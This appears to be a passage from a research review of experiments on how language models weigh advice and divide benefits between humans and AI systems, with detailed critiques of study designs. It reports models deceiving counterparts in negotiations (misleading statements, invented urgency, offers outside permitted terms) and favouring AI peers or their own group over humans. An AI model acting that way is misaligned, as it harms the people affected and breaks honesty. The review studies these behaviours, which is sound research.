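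Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they followed the earlier human studies instead of matching their prompts to each other. A cleaner comparison would ask for ratings with the records shown and for bets without them. If the ratings and bets still disagreed when the model had the same information, the difference would be between its stated and revealed trust.

Changing only the form of the bet can reverse the result. *Does GPT Distrust Algorithms?* (Bo, Mok and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, followed Dietvorst's original experiment more closely. GPT-3.5 went through a series of student-performance predictions in a conversation and then chose whether to bet on a statistical program or its own judgement. It almost always chose the program if it had not seen the program's predictions. After seeing them, including the mistakes, it chose the program 34% of the time if it had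 also made its own predictions and 12% if it had not. GPT-3.5 thus appeared averse to algorithms in this experiment, but too fond of them in the later study's betting experiment, where it favoured them in all six tasks.

### Changing an answer after advice

Bajaj and Tiganj measured influence directly, using invented groups of advisers. They asked Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1 yes-or-no questions covering reading comprehension, multi-step reasoning and moral judgement. They told the models in each prompt that one, three, five or nine "friends", "experts" or "other LLMs" had all given the same answer. That answer was right half the time, at random, so the advice contained no useful information and any difference in influence between the groups came from their labels.

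In a second experiment, one human and one LLM gave opposite answers. When a model changed the answer it had given without advice, the researchers counted how often it switched to the human's answer.

| Questions | Followed nine wrong experts | Followed nine wrong LLMs | Switches towards an expert, against an LLM | Switches towards a friend, against an LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% | 91% | 40% |
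| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% | 95% | 38% |
| Moral judgement | 63.9% | 38.7% | 81% | 28% |

Experts had far more influence than LLMs on all three kinds of question. Nine friends had about as much influence as nine LLMs, within two percentage points. When a friend and an LLM directly contradicted each other, models that changed their answer usually chose the LLM's.

The first two columns of figures overstate the influence of advice, because the models would have got some of these questions wrong anyway. On reading comprehension, they got 10% to 12% of questions wrong without advice, so wrong advice from LLMs added only about five percentage points to the error rate, while wrong advice from experts added about 25. The results on moral questions are harder to interpret, because the dataset's answers are open to dispute and some models disagreed with more than a third of them before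 receiving any advice.

The finding that models prefer LLMs to friends is also based on few cases, because models changed their answers in only 4% to 13% of the direct conflicts. The 40% figure for reading comprehension comes from about 98 switches and is the least certain of the three.

For Llama 3.3 70B, Bajaj and Tiganj could also see the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" before it answered, which can reveal influence too weak to change the answer. On reading comprehension, nine friends giving a wrong answer typically multiplied the model's odds of giving that answer by about 10, nine LLMs by about 40 and nine experts by nearly 3,000.

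### Reverse algorithm aversion

In *Human aversion?*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They report that ChatGPT-4 discounts advice from humans, and call this reverse algorithm aversion.

Their experiment had the model combine two numerical predictions into one. In each round it saw how accurate the two predictors had been in the previous round, along with their new predictions. The prompt described the predictors as two humans, two machine-learning algorithms, one of each, or two unidentified sources. The researchers ran 200 rounds for each pairing and order, and worked out how much each prediction had influenced the final one:

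*weight on the human = distance from the final answer to the algorithm's prediction ÷ the sum of its distances to both predictions.*

If the human predicts 40, the algorithm predicts 60 and the model answers 55, its answer is 5 away from the algorithm's prediction and 15 away from the human's. The human's weight is 5 ÷ 20, or 25%, and the algorithm's is 15 ÷ 20, or 75%.

When both predictors had made similarly large errors, the "human" label reduced a prediction's weight by 1.5 percentage points compared with an unidentified source. The "machine learning" label had no detectable effect. The result was similar when both had made small errors, with the "human" label reducing the weight by 1.2 points.

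These are small effects from one model on one prediction task, and the analysis makes them hard to interpret. The two weights in a round always add up to 100%, so two predictors labelled "human" average 50% each, however little the model trusts people. Only the mixed pairs can show a preference between humans and algorithms. The regressions appear to pool them with the other pairs, which would hide part of any gap. The regressions also compare each label with an unidentified source, not with the other label.

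Two other claims by Feng and colleagues have even weaker support. They write that the model penalised human errors more severely than algorithmic ones. But in their regression for large errors, each extra unit of past error reduced the weight given to a human's advice by 0.063 points more than for an unidentified source, and the weight given to an algorithm's by 0.075 points more. They also conclude that the model's trust scores do not match the weights it used, because the "human" label significantly reduced the weight but not the score. Yet the score fell by 1.0 point and the weight by 1.5, and given the uncertainty in both estimates, the two effects could easily be the same size. When errors were small, the label significantly reduced the trust score too.

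### Expertise and humanity

Much of the conflict between these studies comes from labels such as "human expert" and "LLM", which differ in the expertise they imply as well as in whether the adviser is human. Experiments that vary only the human's expertise find large effects. In the 2024 study by Bo and colleagues, GPT-3.5 had to bet on either a statistical program or a human to predict who would reoffend. It chose the program at least 85% of the time when the human was a college student and at most 12% of the time when the human was a probation officer. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested 11 models on multiple-choice questions with a one-line endorsement of one answer. On medical exam questions, a small DeepSeek-R1 model's accuracy fell by 2 points when a first-year medical student endorsed a wrong answer, and by 36 points when a board-certified physician did.

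Labels for machines imply expertise too. Feng and colleagues compared a "machine learning algorithm" with a plain "human", and the algorithm may have seemed better qualified because it sounds like a tool built for numerical prediction. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic were particularly likely to accept a wrong answer when a lookup tool returned it. A model that defers to a cardiologist over "an LLM" and to a database over a friend may in both cases be choosing the more credible source on the question.

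Expertise can't explain all of the results, however. In the 2024 betting experiment, the models favoured the algorithm even though only the human had a professional title. A real difference in accuracy can't explain this either, because the researchers gave the two predictors equally good records across the trials. The bias was strong enough to outweigh both the title and the evidence in the prompt.

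Labels may also matter less when the model can assess the advice itself. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* found only small effects from calling a source an expert when both sources gave the same argument. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) had GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge comments that contained logical fallacies and were labelled as written by a human, an AI or a mixture of the two. The models' judgements stayed fairly stable whatever the label, while 505 people were more easily misled when the comment was attributed to a human. The models in this test saw the whole argument, whereas Bajaj and Tiganj showed theirs only a "yes" or a "no".

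### Humans and AI systems without credentials

The simplest way to separate the effect of an adviser's expertise from the effect of its being human is to give neither side any credentials. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) did this in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, which tested 12 openly available models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They adapted the psychologist Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, in which people often agreed with a group that was plainly wrong about the length of a line.

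Each model first answered a question alone. If it was right, it saw the question again with seven identical wrong answers from other "participants". The prompt labelled these participants as AI assistants, as humans or not at all. Because the researchers kept only questions the model had already answered correctly, its ordinary errors could not inflate the results as they did for Bajaj and Tiganj.

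The models adopted the wrong answer 17.4% of the time when it came from AI assistants and 11.8% when it came from humans. This difference of 5.6 points is statistically significant (95% interval 3.4 to 7.8). Without labels, the rate was 13.3%, so most of the difference came from following AI assistants more rather than following humans less. The models may have treated unlabelled participants as human, which would explain why the human label changed the rate so little.

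This is the best evidence so far that models give other AI systems' opinions extra weight when nobody has stated expertise, but they may favour any group they are told they belong to. The prompt told the model that it was an AI assistant and that some participants were AI assistants "like you". When Soffer and colleagues instead assigned the model to an arbitrary Group Blue, it followed its own group 16.4% of the time and Group Green 4.2%. That gap is more than twice the one between AI assistants and humans.

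A lone human dissenter did not make the models less likely to follow a wrong AI majority. They followed it 20.0% of the time when one human gave the correct answer and six AI assistants gave the wrong one, compared with 17.4% when all seven were wrong.

Both effects depended on the models answering immediately. When the prompt asked them to explain their reasoning first, they followed wrong AI assistants 8.1% of the time and wrong humans 7.4% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The human dissenter now slightly reduced agreement with the AI majority, to 6.9%. The largest of these models has 72 billion parameters and none is from 2026, so the results may not apply to current systems, which commonly reason before they act.

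### The missing comparison

Testing advisers without stated expertise does not show what happens when both are experts, which is the more important case in practice. A hospital's agent, for example, would choose between a doctor and a diagnostic system, both with some claim to competence. Testing this requires four labels: a person, an AI system, and each of these with the same stated qualification. The researcher can then measure the effect of expertise separately for humans and AI systems, and check whether models still follow one more than the other when their qualifications are equal.

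Shapira and colleagues tested a suitable way to state the qualification. They told models what percentage of previous questions a source had answered correctly, and the models followed its wrong answers more often as that percentage rose. The researchers did not say whether the source was human or AI, so adding that to the same sentence would supply the missing comparison. As in the hiring experiment by Bohren and colleagues, if the accuracy figures closed a gap between how often models followed human and AI advice, that gap would have come from beliefs about accuracy. A gap that remained could reflect favouritism or doubt about the figures.

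No published study seems to have run this test in full. The closest is a variant of the ratings by Bo and colleagues that gave the algorithm a speciality to match the human's, for example by pairing a driver with an "autonomous driving algorithm". The preference for humans shrank, so unequal expertise had caused part of it, but every model still rated the human higher. However, naming a speciality indicates competence only vaguely, and a driver and a driving algorithm may not have seemed equally good in 2024. The variant also measured only stated trust, and the rerun found that the preference for humans in the ordinary ratings had since disappeared.

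The full comparison also has to account for how readily each model changes its answer. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 adopted an answer from a credible source 98% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 did so only 27% of the time, even though the suggested answer was correct in half of the cases. A gap of five percentage points between human and AI advisers would be small relative to Sonnet 5's rate, but nearly a fifth of Opus 5's.

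## Testing trust, bargaining and cooperation with human and AI counterparts

Unlike most advisers, the counterpart in an economic game has money at stake. It can also respond to the model's move, for instance by keeping a transfer instead of repaying it or by refusing a low offer. The model's move therefore depends on its prediction of what the counterpart will do as well as on the weight it gives to the counterpart's gain. In the task that Wang and colleagues used, by contrast, agents divide points between recipients who cannot react.

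### Changing only the label

A label test in one of these games changes only the words that identify the counterpart as a human, an AI system or another copy of the same model. The researcher also has to set the counterpart's moves in advance and ask the model to predict them, preferably in separate runs so that the question doesn't influence the model's own move.

Fixing the counterpart's moves in advance matters most in games with several rounds. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that models' cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma depended on the counterpart's strategy, its reputation and the emotions it displayed. Suppose a model starts slightly less generous towards an AI than towards a human, and the AI responds by giving less too. After 20 rounds the gap may be large, but most of it will come from the exchange of moves rather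 than from the label.

A model can have good reason to treat humans and AI systems unequally if it predicts that they will respond differently. In an ultimatum game over $10, a model that predicts people will refuse anything under $4 and AI systems will accept as little as $1 earns the most by offering people $4 and AI systems $1, regardless of which it favours.

A researcher can state the odds of cooperation in the prompt instead of asking the model to estimate them. Xie and colleagues did this in a game without identity labels. The model could take a safe $5, which left the other player with nothing, or trust the other player. If it trusted, there was a 46% chance that the other player would cooperate and each would get $10. Otherwise the model would get nothing and the other player would get $20. Trusting was worth $4.60 on average, less than the safe option, but GPT-4 chose it 72% of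 the time. It took the risk only 21% of the time when the same odds were presented as a gamble with no other player. If a researcher labelled the other player "human" or "AI", the model's expected payoff from trusting would be the same for both. Provided the model relied on the stated odds, any difference in trust would have to come from something else, such as a preference for benefiting one of them.

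Researchers also need to compare a model's behaviour under each label with that model's usual behaviour, because some models are much more cooperative than others. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found a 48-fold difference in cooperation between models. The company that made a model explained more of the variation in cooperation and trust than its size, generation or reasoning ability did. In ultimatum games, Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50% of the money, while OpenAI's newest models offered less. If one researcher tests a generous model with a human label and another tests a stingy model with an AI label, the difference between their results is almost no evidence about the effect of the labels.

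### Trust games with older models

Xie and colleagues ran the best-known comparison of human and AI labels in a trust game. Most of their models, which date from 2023 or earlier, sent more money when the prompt called the second player a human rather than an LLM. The study gives exact figures only for Vicuna-33b, which had a gap of $1.24, and shows the other models' results in a chart.

Vicuna's gap was large for the effect of a label, although the comparison figures come from other models. GPT-4 sent $0.76 more to a player described as female than to one described as male. Directly instructing text-davinci-003 not to trust the other player lowered its transfers by $1.26.

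The prompts make it hard to say what caused the preference for humans. The researchers gave each model a human character and told it to "completely forget that you are an ai model", so it may have favoured the human as one of its own group. They also introduced the two kinds of player differently. They added "The other player is a real person" to the character description for the human version, but rewrote the rules of the game for the AI version so that the model faced "a complicated LLM", a phrase that might itself invite caution.

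One of GPT-4's characters sent all $10 to the human and $5 to the LLM. It attributed the $10 to its belief in people's goodness and fair play, and the $5 partly to uncertainty about the LLM's identity. Under the rules, the other player's identity was unknown in both cases, but the character cited this only as a reason to send the LLM less.

### Number guessing against humans and AI systems

*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) is a more recent experiment that varies the opponent's identity in a game where generosity hardly matters. It tested 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each player guesses a number from 0 to 100, and the closest to two thirds of the average guess wins. If everyone guessed at random, the average would be 50 and the best guess about 33. A player who expects others to work this out should guess 22, one who expects them to go a step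 further should guess 15, and so on down to 0. People typically stop after one or two steps.

Kim told the models they were playing against "humans", "other AI models" or "AI models like you", and ran each version 50 times per model. The table shows the median guesses for six of the models.

| Model | Against humans | Against other AI models | Against "AI models like you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |
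| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 19 | 8 | 7.75 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 15 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Kim classifies 21 of the 28 models as treating the three kinds of opponent differently in the expected order. Two more, both versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash, also guessed significantly lower against AI models than against humans, but Kim excluded them because they guessed higher against "AI models like you" than against other AI models. Including these two, 23 of the 28 models played differently against AI models than against humans.

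The label has a very large effect here, but it isn't favouritism, because a lower guess gives the opponents nothing. It is the better move against players who guess low. If humans average 30, the winning number is 20, and a guess of 0 would probably lose. Against AI opponents that all guess 0, a guess of 20 would lose. A model playing only to win should therefore change its guess whenever it expects different play.

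Whether the models' expectations were right depends on which AI systems they face. A rough calculation from Kim's data suggests that if all 28 models played one another after reading the "other AI models" prompt, their guesses would average about 8.6, so the winning number would be about 5.8. A typical Claude guess of 8 or 9 would beat GPT-5's 0, which means the models that guessed 0 overestimated AI systems in general. But they were right about strong opponents, because if the field contained only the 12 models that usually guessed 0 against AI systems, the winning number would be about 1, and 0 would be an excellent guess.

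Kim describes the pattern as self-awareness and concludes that models rank themselves as more rational than other AI systems, and AI systems as more rational than humans. The evidence that models rank themselves above other AI systems is much weaker than the evidence that they rank AI systems above humans. Across the 21 models, the median guess fell by an average of 15.6 points between the human and AI prompts, but by only 1.15 points more when the AI opponents were described as "like you". Thirteen of the 21 had the same median in both AI versions, mostly because they were already at 0, the lowest possible guess. A model could also guess lower against similar opponents because their guesses are easier to predict, even if it rates them no more rational than other AI systems.

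Kim suggests that models with these beliefs may give less weight to what people tell them, but the game doesn't test this. A high opinion of AI opponents' reasoning could even make a model less cooperative towards them. In a one-round trust game, a model that expects AI systems to reason perfectly and keep everything they receive should send them less than it sends to people. Most of the models in the study by Xie and colleagues did send less to AI systems, but the study did not record how much they expected to get back, so it is unknown whether such expectations explain the result.

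### Negotiation with newer models

Few studies seem to have tested models from 2025 and 2026 in trust, ultimatum or negotiation games where the only change is whether the counterpart is labelled human or AI. Several recent studies come close, and their results show what such a test would need to control.

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had groups of three players trade coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. People played only with people and LLMs only with LLMs, so the study compares how the two bargain, not how they treat each other. In the medium-difficulty version, LLMs achieved up to 62% of the greatest possible gain from trade and people 59%. The LLMs made cautious proposals that left much of the gain to other players, who usually accepted. People made proposals that fitted common ideas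 of fairness, but other players rejected these more often.

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are now old, but the difference between LLMs and people matters for any label test. A negotiator who knew that LLMs accept most proposals and people accept fewer would make different offers to each. To tell good strategy from bias, a researcher would need to know how often each kind of counterpart accepts a given offer.

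*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, in seven negotiation games, with the same model negotiating on both sides. One side's agent could either talk to its user, simulated by another model, or read only a written description of what the user wanted. When the agent could talk to the user, that side's payout was 13.7% higher on average, and 25.9% higher in the ultimatum game.

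However, the agents treated the other side worse. Misleading statements, invented urgency and offers outside the permitted terms became about twice as common, even when the user sent only neutral stock replies, which did not improve the payout. A model can thus treat an AI counterpart worse because of who is on the model's own side, even if the counterpart has not changed. A label test that compared a human bargaining for themselves with an AI agent bargaining for a client would mix the effect of identity with the effect of representing someone. To avoid this, both counterparts should act for themselves, or both should act for somebody else.

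### Playing against one's own name

The most detailed cooperation experiment, *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025), compares two kinds of AI counterpart. Models played a 20-round public goods game in which the prompt identified the other player either as "another AI agent" or by the model's own name. In the second case, GPT-4o, for example, read that it would play with GPT-4o.

Two players each receive 10 points per round and decide how many to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally, so a player who contributes *C* when the total contribution is *T* finishes the round with

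*(10 − C) + 1.6 × T ÷ 2.*

If one player contributes 8 points and the other 2, the pool of 10 becomes 16, and each gets 8 back. The first player finishes with 2 + 8 = 10 points, the same as if nobody had contributed, and the second finishes with 8 + 8 = 16. If both had contributed everything, each would have finished with 16.

In the first study, GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3 235B. No model faced itself, even if it was told it did. Each model was also told to put collective welfare first, told to maximise its own payoff, or given neither instruction. Each pair played 100 games under each label for each of the nine combinations of these conditions. The prompt repeated the opponent's label at the start of every round, and the models explained their reasoning before they chose.

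A second study repeated the games with reworded prompts, no reminders of the opponent's identity and no request for reasoning. The table shows how many more points per round a model contributed when the prompt named that same model as the opponent. Each figure is the average of three reported differences, one for each instruction the other player could be given.

| Model | First study, cooperative instruction | First study, selfish instruction | Second study, cooperative instruction | Second study, selfish instruction |
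|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.1 | +2.1 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.2 | +3.4 | −0.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.7 | −0.4 | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.8 | +3.4 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

In the first study, GPT-4o and Qwen3 gave less to a supposed copy of themselves when given cooperative instructions and more when given selfish ones. Claude Sonnet 4 mainly showed the increase under selfish instructions. Long and Teplica write at one point that pairs with two selfish instructions gave less, but their table shows all four models giving 2.0 to 3.3 points more, which also fits their conclusion.

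Llama 4 was probably matching Qwen3's contributions and was little affected by the name, although it looks like an exception and Long and Teplica treat it as one. Its contributions changed in the same direction as Qwen3's. When Qwen3 had the cooperative instruction, it gave 2.8 points less under the own-name label, and Llama 4 gave 1.6 less. When Qwen3 had the selfish instruction, it gave 3.4 more and Llama 4 gave 2.3 more. Llama 4 was also the only model without a gap of two or three points in the first round, before it had seen any of its opponent's moves. Testing Llama 4 against a scripted opponent would have settled whether it was responding to the name or to Qwen3's contributions.

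The other models could have produced this pattern without recognising themselves. A model told to cooperate already gives a lot, so it has more room to give less, and a model told to be selfish has more room to give more. Anything that distracts the models from these instructions would tend to pull both towards the middle, and the repeated reminders of the rules and the opponent's name may have done so. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote in capital letters that it was reading the seventh reminder.

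In the second study, most of the effects shrank to less than a point and some reversed. When instructed to be selfish, GPT-4o gave its namesake 2.1 points more in the first study and 0.4 points less in the second. Because the researchers changed the wording, the reminders and the request for reasoning together, it is unclear which change mattered. The new wording also introduced a difference between the labels. The prompt for the unnamed AI described the model as playing "against" an "opponent", while the prompt with the model's own name described it as playing "with" the other player.

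A third study used the reworded prompts and had four copies of a model play together for 50 games, so the own-name label was now true. With a cooperative instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 gave up to 2.5 points more per round under its own name, and Llama 4 gave up to 1.5 more. In the first study, the cooperative instruction had been associated with lower giving for most models. Qwen3 with a selfish instruction also gave up to 2.5 points more, while GPT-4o showed no significant change. Seven of the 12 combinations of model and instruction showed a significant difference.

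It is also unclear whether the models understood that the name was theirs. In the first study, Claude Sonnet 4 was told it was playing with Claude Sonnet 4 and wrote that "this suggests I'm playing against another AI". *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) asked models from four families which family they belonged to. When the prompt gave no label, they named the right family in only 35% of answers. When it gave a false label, they repeated it in 78% of answers and named the true family in 11%. A researcher who wants a model to think it is playing with itself should therefore say "another copy of you" and check that the model has understood.

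Long and Teplica never told a model that it was playing with a human. Both of their labels describe AI systems, so the experiment can test whether a model treats an AI with its own name differently from an unnamed AI, but not whether it treats AI systems differently from people. They suggest adding a human label in future work. The same design could then measure both differences by comparing each of the other two labels with the unnamed AI.

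*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) told nine models, most of them from 2025 and 2026, how similar their counterpart was to them. The effect on cooperation varied drastically from model to model. Some cooperated much less when the prompt described the same comparison as differences rather than similarities. Cooperation based on similarity was also hard to achieve in games with more than two players, whereas some models in Long and Teplica's study had given more to three named copies of themselves.

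### How people treat players labelled as AI

Experiments on people include a cleaner version of the label test. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people bargained in groups of three over 12 points. Any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing. Players saw each opponent labelled as human or AI, but all of them were human, and nobody knew how they themselves were labelled. The players behind the two labels therefore had the same abilities and incentives.

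In mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned £0.73 per round and those labelled as human earned £0.88, a difference of about 18%. When players labelled as human faced one opponent of each kind, their first proposal gave 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". Players labelled as AI were somewhat less likely to be part of the final agreement (83.5% of rounds against 88.2%), but most of the earnings gap came from worse terms in the agreements they joined. Telling participants that the AI acted for a human rather than itself made no clear difference.

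People labelled as AI also offered less to "AI" opponents, which is unsurprising because they didn't know about their own label. The experiment doesn't show whether participants expected AI players to accept less or cared less about what AI players received. It does show that people earned less for the same behaviour when they were labelled as AI. A model that predicts lower offers from people who know it is an AI could therefore be right, and might bargain harder with them for that reason alone.

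People don't treat AI systems worse in every setting, and conversation seems to increase cooperation with them. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2. Without chat, people cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds. This rose to 84% with one conversation before the game and 85% with a chat before every round. People who chatted before every round with a human partner cooperated about eight percentage points less than those with an AI partner. That difference was borderline statistically significant and was no longer detectable in the last three of the seven games.

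This experiment changed the partner's behaviour along with its identity. GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation at least nine times in ten and rarely defected first, so people may have cooperated because it was a reliable partner. When they could chat before every round, people's most common strategy against the AI was to cooperate whatever it did, while their most common strategy against a human was to copy the partner's previous move. The results show that people who chat with an AI can cooperate with it as much as with a person. Anwar and Georgalos did not include pairs of humans who couldn't chat, so it is unclear whether people would cooperate less with an AI than with a person if they couldn't talk.

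## Testing how models divide benefits between AI and human recipients

In an allocation task, a model divides points between two recipients and gets nothing itself. The recipients can't refuse the points or repay them, so the model's predictions about their behaviour shouldn't affect the split. An uneven split is therefore more direct evidence of favouritism than a low offer in a bargaining game.

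The evidence is still imperfect because a model might choose a split for reasons other than group bias, such as thinking that one recipient needs the points more or wanting to create the most points in total. It might also favour a group only when it can do so without giving anything up.

### The minimal-group experiment

Tajfel used tasks of this kind to show that people favour their own group even when the groups are arbitrary. Wang and colleagues adapted his method for 64 agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They randomly divided the agents into two equal groups. In each trial, an agent saw a table of two rows and 13 columns and chose one column. The top number in that column went to one recipient and the bottom number to the other. The agent knew which group each recipient belonged to, but the recipients did not learn who had made the choice.

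The researchers used three families of tables, which differ in how much the other recipient loses for each point of favouritism. Here are four of the 13 columns from each, with the top recipient's points first.

| Loss per point gained | Column 1 | Column 4 | Column 7 | Column 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About two points | 12, −21 | 6, −9 | 0, 0 | −9, 6 |
| One point | 18, 6 | 15, 9 | 12, 12 | 9, 15 |
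| About half a point | 19, −14 | 7, −8 | −2, −2 | −8, 7 |

Column 7 is always an even split, and lower columns favour the top recipient. When the recipients came from different groups, the top one always belonged to the agent's own group. An agent might also pick low columns simply because it favours whoever comes first, so the researchers included trials in which both recipients came from the same group. The bias is the difference:

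*bias = average column when both recipients share a group − average column when they come from different groups.*

If agents choose column 7 for two members of the same group and column 4 for a mixed pair, the bias is three columns. In the one-for-one table, column 4 gives the agent's own group member 15 points and the outsider 9, when each could have had 12.

### When the other group is human

In another condition, all 64 agents belonged to one group, and the researchers told them the other group was entirely human. The table below shows the bias, calculated from the study's averages. The last column covers trials in which the researchers had undermined the agents' belief that the other group was human.

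| Loss per point gained | Other group made up of agents | Other group labelled human | Labelled human, belief undermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| About two points | 2.1 | under 0.1 | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| One point | 2.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 to 4.3 |
| About half a point | 3.8 | under 0.1 | 1.1 to 4.9 |

When both groups were agents, the agents clearly favoured their own group. In the one-for-one table, they gave a member of their own group about 14.8 points on average and an outsider 9.2. Swapping the table's rows reversed the direction of the choices, as expected if the agents were choosing by group membership rather than position.

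The bias was largest in the table where favouritism reduced the outsider's points least, but that result is also the hardest to interpret. Column 1 of that table creates five points in total and column 7 loses four, so an agent that only wanted the highest total would choose one end or the other. With two recipients from the same group, it would have no reason to prefer either end, and its choices would average out near the middle. With a mixed pair, even a slight preference for its own group could determine which end it chose. The two-for-one table gives better evidence of favouritism, because the agents favoured their own group there even though this reduced the total.

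The human label removed the bias in all three tables. The standard errors are consistent with a remaining bias of about half a column, but not with one as large as the bias between agents. Over repeated trials, agents dealing with other agents became steadily more biased, while those dealing with supposed humans treated the groups more and more alike.

This even treatment depended on the agents believing that the recipients were human. When the researchers undermined that belief, the bias returned. The weakest manipulation produced a bias of about one column or less, but in two of the three tables the strongest produced a larger bias than the one between agents.

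Wang and colleagues describe this as bias under uncertainty, but the manipulation pushed agents towards believing that no humans were present. An agent that believed this would have treated the recipients as it treated other agents. The experiment doesn't show what happens under ordinary doubt, such as when a sender claims to be a person and the agent has no evidence for or against the claim.

### Whether this is solidarity among AI systems

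The agents were loyal to an arbitrary group, and the prompts never told them that they were AI. Each agent had a label such as "Student 32 in Group A" and the profile of a boarding-school pupil. One agent gave its own group member 19 points and the outsider −14, explaining that it wanted to support its "classmate". It had split the points evenly between two members of the same group, citing fairness.

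Labelling the outsiders as human moved the agents' choices two to four columns in the outsiders' favour, so GPT-4o-mini treated human outsiders better than AI outsiders. If the agents had favoured AI systems over humans, the label should have increased the bias, because the outsiders would then have differed from them in two ways.

This may be because the model follows a norm of treating humans fairly, which it may have learned in training, and splits the points evenly whenever the norm applies. That explanation is simpler than a preference for humans that happened to cancel the model's loyalty to its group, since the preference would have had to shift its choices by about two columns in one table and four in another to cancel the bias so closely in both. The label may also have made the agents more careful by suggesting that real people would gain or lose.

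In the advice experiment by Soffer and colleagues, too, sharing an arbitrary group had a larger effect than sharing the AI label. Wang and colleagues could not compare the two effects because they never put a human in an agent's own group. Putting both humans and AI systems in each group would show the effect of each label separately. The prompt used by Wang and colleagues also told agents that their own final outcome depended on how others allocated points to them. Anonymity prevented anyone from rewarding a particular agent for its choice, but a model might still have acted as if group members look after one another, so the task did not completely rule out expected reciprocity.

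### Favouritism that costs something

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) tested 18 models, including several of the newest from OpenAI and Anthropic. An agent divided ten points between a member of its own arbitrary group and a member of another. The experiment compared a version in which the agent could not keep any points with one in which it could keep some.

Chen measured favouritism as the points given to the insider minus those given to the outsider. Twelve of the 15 OpenAI models responded strongly to the group names when giving was free. In these models, showing the names increased favouritism by a median of about 6 points when giving was free and about 2 when it was costly. Chen concludes that a bare label has a large effect only when giving is free.

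However, the gap fell partly because an agent that keeps points has fewer to divide. An agent that splits ten points 8 to 2 produces a gap of 6. One that keeps six points and splits the other four 3 to 1 produces a gap of only 2, but still gives the insider three times as much as the outsider. When the models had no record of earlier rounds, they kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points on average, so insiders' share of the points given away probably fell less than the gap did.

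The newest models differed widely. GPT-5.6 Terra gave almost everything to the insider when giving was free, with a label effect of 9.6 points. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 split the points evenly or almost evenly in both versions. GPT-4o-mini, which Wang and colleagues used, had a label effect of 2.7 points when giving was free and 1.5 when it was costly.

The agents responded more to what they had seen their group do than to its name. Chen gave them invented records of ten earlier rounds, then had them make costly allocations between familiar players with the group labels hidden.

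| Model | Each group had favoured itself | Everyone had split evenly | Own group had favoured outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +5.7 | +0.9 | −5.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +9.0 | +0.2 | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | +5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

Chen attributes the favouritism to conformity because it reversed when the group's habits did, which a fixed loyalty to the group would not do. Even Astra, which had treated everyone equally when left to itself, copied favouritism after seeing others practise it. Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards outsiders much more readily than favouritism towards its own group.

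Conformity may also explain why the bias grew over time in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Their agents kept notes on past trials, so an agent that started with a slight bias could strengthen it by following its own example. In Chen's study, GPT-4o-mini favoured its group by 4.5 points when the record contained only its own past favouritism. All of Chen's recipients were AI agents, so it remains unknown whether a human label would still prevent bias after an agent had watched its group treat humans badly.

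Assigning a model a character can also affect the result. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found that in one version of a minimal-group test, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B refused to allocate 23.8% of the time without an assigned character, but 1.9% to 2.5% of the time with one. The school characters that Wang and colleagues used may likewise have made their agents more willing to favour a group. In the gpt-oss-120B test, favouritism was also about 40% weaker when the task was altered, perhaps because the model was less likely to recognise a famous experiment and reproduce its known result.

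### Dictator games with AI and human recipients

None of these experiments offers an AI and a human the same benefit without placing them in groups. A dictator game can, because the model can give to an AI in one round and to a human in another. The model's self-interest affects how much it gives, but should affect both gifts equally.

*Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism* (2023) tested text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT. The model shared a much larger part of its money with another AI agent than with a human or a charity. This is consistent with a preference for AI systems, but the human was the experimenter. The model may have treated the AI agent as a fellow player and assumed the experimenter, who was running the game, did not need a share. A fair comparison would put a human in the same role as the AI agent.

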